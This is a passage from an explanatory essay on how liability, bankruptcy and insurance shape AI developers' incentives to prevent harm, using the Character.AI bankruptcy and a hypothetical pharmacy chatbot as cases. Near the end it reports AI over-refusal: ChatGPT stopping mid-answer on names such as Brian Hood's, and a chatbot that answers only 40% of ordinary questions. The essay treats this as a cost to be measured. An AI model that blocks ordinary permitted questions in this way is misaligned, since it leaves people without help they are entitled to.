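In the pharmacy example, strict liability leads the developer to make the fix because it would otherwise owe $500,000. But suppose the developer has only $150,000 available for damages and pays for precautions out of revenue. If it skips the fix, it loses the $150,000 and goes bankrupt. If it makes the fix, it spends $120,000 and still owes more than $150,000 in damages, so it loses $270,000 in all. Skipping the fix is therefore cheaper, even though the fix would prevent three injuries a year. If the pharmacy does no checking, the fix saves money only when the developer has more than $320,000 available for damages.

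The AI company Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Jones (2026) notes in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the parties had settled the *Garcia* case over Sewell Setzer's death, and that it was dismissed the same month.

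Liability was only part of the cause of Character.ai's bankruptcy. The chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. But Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company considered its business unsustainable even without the legal costs. Its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, while computing alone cost $10 million a month in 2025. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to figures in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). A company in that position may well run out of money before a lawsuit over this year's chats reaches a verdict, so it has less financial reason to prevent the harm.

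The auction ended in December. A firm called Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid worth more than $32 million, and Disney won a licence and some other assets for $20 million, according to Character.ai's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Adding Disney's $20 million brings the total to $44.7 million, which is less than Character.ai's debts even before legal fees.

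Such money usually goes to other creditors before injured people. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with security over the company's property are paid first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy. Injured people then generally share what is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. The early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not explain how the court would treat the remaining lawsuits.

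The buyer may also acquire the business without liability for what happened before the sale. The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Rijo (2026) explains in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that an earlier $10 million contract with Smirks and Pangs required a court finding that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale. The court had not yet settled the terms of the final order when the auction ended.

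A reasonable argument for such protection is that buyers will pay more for a business if they do not inherit unknown lawsuits, and the extra money goes to creditors, including victims with existing claims. The buyer would also still be liable for harm the chatbot does under the buyer's management. But people whose injuries come to light later lose most, because the old company has no money left and the new one owes them nothing. If sellers can expect to leave such claims behind, they also have less reason to be careful.

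Garcia had also sued Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders. A second defendant with money can protect the victim and restore some of the incentive. The economists Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier studied a similar solution for ordinary products in 2005. De Chiara and colleagues summarise their work as showing that making users solely liable for harm to others works well if users can pay and can see how safe the product is. If users cannot pay in full, making the manufacturer cover the shortfall may be desirable.

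### Insurance, and insurers that exclude AI

Lawmakers could instead require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as most countries require of drivers. Suppose the developer with $150,000 must insure itself against all claims, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay. The premium is $500,000 without the fix and $200,000 with it. Spending $120,000 on the fix saves the developer $300,000 in premiums, so it makes the fix, and the insurer compensates the victims.

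Liability insurance preserves a developer's incentive to make its AI safer only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has done so. If it cannot, it charges every developer the same premium, and insurance removes the incentive that liability created. Economists call this moral hazard. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found signs of it in a 2004 study of traffic deaths in American states between 1970 and 1998. They compared states as they adopted compulsory insurance or no-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability for accidents. Wider insurance led to more deaths, and no-fault laws raised deaths by about 6%. The result suggests that people respond to liability and insurance can weaken the response.

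Insurers of AI companies may also have too few past claims to set accurate premiums, and the models keep changing. Insurers can still ask for test results, inspect a company's safeguards and refuse to cover careless applicants, but it is uncertain whether they will do this well for AI.

A more immediate problem is that some insurers are reducing their cover. Most American businesses have a commercial general liability policy, which covers claims by outsiders, and many insurers base these policies on standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office. In January 2026 that organisation introduced an exclusion for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising out of generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick. Insurers can choose whether to use it. Jones Day (2026) adds that the insurer Berkley has its own exclusion, which Berkley labels "Absolute".

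The law firm Lathrop GPM warns that the exclusions apply whether a business built the AI tool or obtained it from someone else, and that even incidental use may trigger them. The father's overdose is a bodily injury arising out of generative AI, so a pharmacy whose policy contained this exclusion might have to pay him from its own funds. It could still be covered by another policy, such as one for professional errors.

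*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that in August 2026 there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, and no admitted product (one from a state-licensed insurer) to replace the lost cover. That is a small number of exclusions for a country with millions of businesses, but it may grow quickly. A specialist quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) expects rapid adoption in most kinds of policy, though nobody yet knows how broad the exclusions will be.

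Insurers have good reason to be nervous because AI claims may arrive together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 pharmacies, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 claim in a given year. It expects ten claims, or $1 million. If the pharmacies' errors are unrelated, it will get more than 20 claims less than once every 500 years. But if all 1,000 use the same model, and claims arise only when a bad update affects them all, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $100 million. The average is still $1 million a year, but a $100 million loss might bankrupt a small insurer.

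John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, objects that broad AI exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so he has a financial interest, but the concern is reasonable. If a pharmacist asks a chatbot to tidy a label's wording and the label turns out to be wrong, it is unclear whether the resulting injury "arises out of" generative AI.

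The exclusions could make AI safer or less safe. A large pharmacy chain without cover has to pay for injuries itself and will probably be more careful. A small one may go bankrupt, so it has less to lose from each further injury. Fenwick compares the exclusions with insurance against hacking, which insurers first excluded from general policies and later sold separately. If insurers do the same for AI, the gap in cover could be temporary.

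Until then, compulsory insurance could amount to a ban, because companies would have to buy cover that nobody sells. Lawmakers could limit the amount of cover required, as the United States has done for nuclear power. Nuclear operators there must buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool, and the law caps their total liability. A cap makes the risk insurable, but it leaves the operator with no financial reason to prevent damage above the cap.

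### Punitive damages for disasters that nobody could pay for

Some AI disasters could be so large that no company or insurer could pay for them. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil argues that ordinary damages therefore give developers too little reason to prevent them. He proposes that courts charge developers for the risk before such a disaster happens, by awarding punitive damages (damages beyond what the victim lost) when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a much larger one.

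Suppose that running a system carries a 1% chance each year of an accident costing $10 million, and a one-in-a-million chance that the same weakness causes a disaster costing $10 trillion. The disaster adds $10 million a year to the expected harm, but the developer will never pay for it. To make the developer account for that risk, a court would have to add $1 billion to the damages for the smaller accident. With a 1% chance of paying them each year, the developer would expect to pay $10 million a year in extra damages, equal to the expected harm from the disaster.

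Weil combines this with compulsory insurance, since a developer would ignore the threat of a $1 billion award it could not pay. If the combination works, insurers will demand better safeguards years before any disaster, which would be an advantage over rules that take effect only after the harm.

The calculation depends heavily on the chance of disaster, which nobody knows. If it is one in ten million, the punitive damages should be $100 million, and if it is one in a hundred thousand, they should be $10 billion. Honest experts could easily disagree by more than a factor of 100. Weil would reply that ignoring the risk amounts to setting it at zero, which is surely wrong for some systems. But a jury might not choose a better number, and an award ten times too high could end useful work.

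American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will be constitutional. The award in this example is a hundred times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, but Weil's award would be for a risk to millions of people outside it. Most states also require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, though legislators could change that.

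The proposal also relies on small accidents happening first. If a type of disaster comes without warning, no one could sue in time to help prevent it. Developers might hide near misses, because revealing one could cost them $1 billion, or might fix only the weaknesses that cause small accidents. Weil would address that last problem by concentrating the extra damages on accidents whose prevention would also make a disaster less likely. Legislators could avoid several of these problems by charging developers an annual fee for the risk. A fee does not require an accident or a plaintiff, but someone would still have to estimate the chance of disaster.

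### What happened in other industries

Other industries offer evidence on whether liability discourages innovation. In 1993 the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared large American manufacturers in the early 1980s, measuring each firm's liability by the cost of its product liability insurance. At the average level, liability raised research and development spending as a share of sales by 15%, but at very high levels it reduced that spending. This is probably because firms first respond to liability by redesigning their products, then give up on them when liability becomes too expensive.

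The study compared firms that differed in many ways, so something other than liability might explain part of the pattern. It also measured research, not injuries. It is evidence against the claim that increasing developer liability always slows innovation, but it cannot show where AI companies fall on the curve.

Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) that liability risk had a strong negative effect on innovation. Around 1990, Vitek went bankrupt after its jaw implants failed in many patients. The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. Similar lawsuits followed over silicone breast implants. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants because that market was too small to justify the risk.

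Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices before and after these events. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others, but the suppliers' own patents on such materials did not fall significantly. Liability therefore reduced innovation mainly among the suppliers' customers. Because patents do not measure safety, the study cannot show how many of the missing implants would have helped patients and how many would have injured them.

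A company that sells a general-purpose model is in a position similar to DuPont's. If pharmacies bring in 0.1% of its revenue and most of its lawsuits, it may forbid medical uses in its terms of service instead of making its medical answers safer. The risk is greatest when the pharmacies cannot pay damages, because their victims will look for a richer defendant, as Vitek's did. Requiring deployers to carry insurance would reduce the pressure on the developer.

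Liability can also affect how carefully people use a product. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 generally ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. In 2012, Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that accidents became less likely as aircraft passed that age, and they found signs that owners and pilots had become more careful. The same trade-off appears in the model of De Chiara and colleagues, where the doctor stops checking once someone else is liable. The aircraft evidence is less relevant to the father, since pilots control the risk of a crash far better than patients control the accuracy of a chatbot.

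Making professionals liable may also encourage others to invent safer tools for them. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that inventors filed significantly fewer patents for medical devices after American states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, especially in fields where malpractice claims are common. Doctors who fear lawsuits are presumably willing to pay for equipment that prevents mistakes. A pharmacy that is liable for wrong doses would have the same reason to pay for a more accurate model, provided it could tell which model was more accurate.

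### Safer products and withdrawn products

A company can reduce its liability by making a product safer or by withdrawing it. The pharmacy could keep its chatbot from causing overdoses by having it refuse every question about medicines, but then nobody would get help from it with their medicines.

Suppose customers value the million answers a year at 60 cents each, or $600,000 in total. With both precautions, the service costs society $280,000, leaving a net benefit of $320,000. Under the mixed rule, the developer pays $220,000 of that cost. If it earns only $150,000 from the service and cannot raise its price, it will withdraw the answers and the net benefit will be lost. Some customers will then look up doses in less accurate sources.

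However, if the answers were worth only $200,000 to customers, withdrawing them would make society better off. Shavell attributed this effect on activity to strict liability. But an outsider who sees only that injuries have fallen cannot tell which of the two cases has occurred.

AI companies have made both kinds of change after lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. At the end of September the company changed ChatGPT's design but left most of the service available. It added controls that let parents link their accounts to their children's, set hours when a child cannot use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress.

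Character.AI went further in October 2025, while the *Garcia* case was pending, and announced that it would withdraw open-ended conversations with its characters from users under 18 by 25 November. The withdrawal may have been justified, since the company had already tried other safeguards for teenagers and the alleged harm was extremely serious. But some teenagers lost something they valued, and may have moved to services with fewer protections.

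The timing suggests that the lawsuits had some influence but does not prove it. The Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into AI companions in September 2025, California passed a law on them in October, and newspapers covered the deaths widely. Character.AI mentioned press reports and questions from regulators when it announced its ban. Because so much happened in three months, nobody can say how much of the change came from the threat of damages.

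Over-refusal can be harder to notice than withdrawal. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain names. One of the names belonged to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely described him as a criminal. Blocking the name prevented further libels of Hood, but it also stopped ChatGPT from giving accurate information about him or anyone else with his name.

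A fair test would therefore count both dangerous answers and refusals of harmless questions. Suppose two pharmacy chatbots each reduce dangerous answers from 100 a year to 20. One still answers 98% of ordinary questions, while the other answers only 40%. A court that counts only injuries will treat the two companies alike, although much of the second's improvement came from refusing to help. Companies already have most of the data for this comparison in their chat logs, and regulators or insurers could require them to publish both figures.
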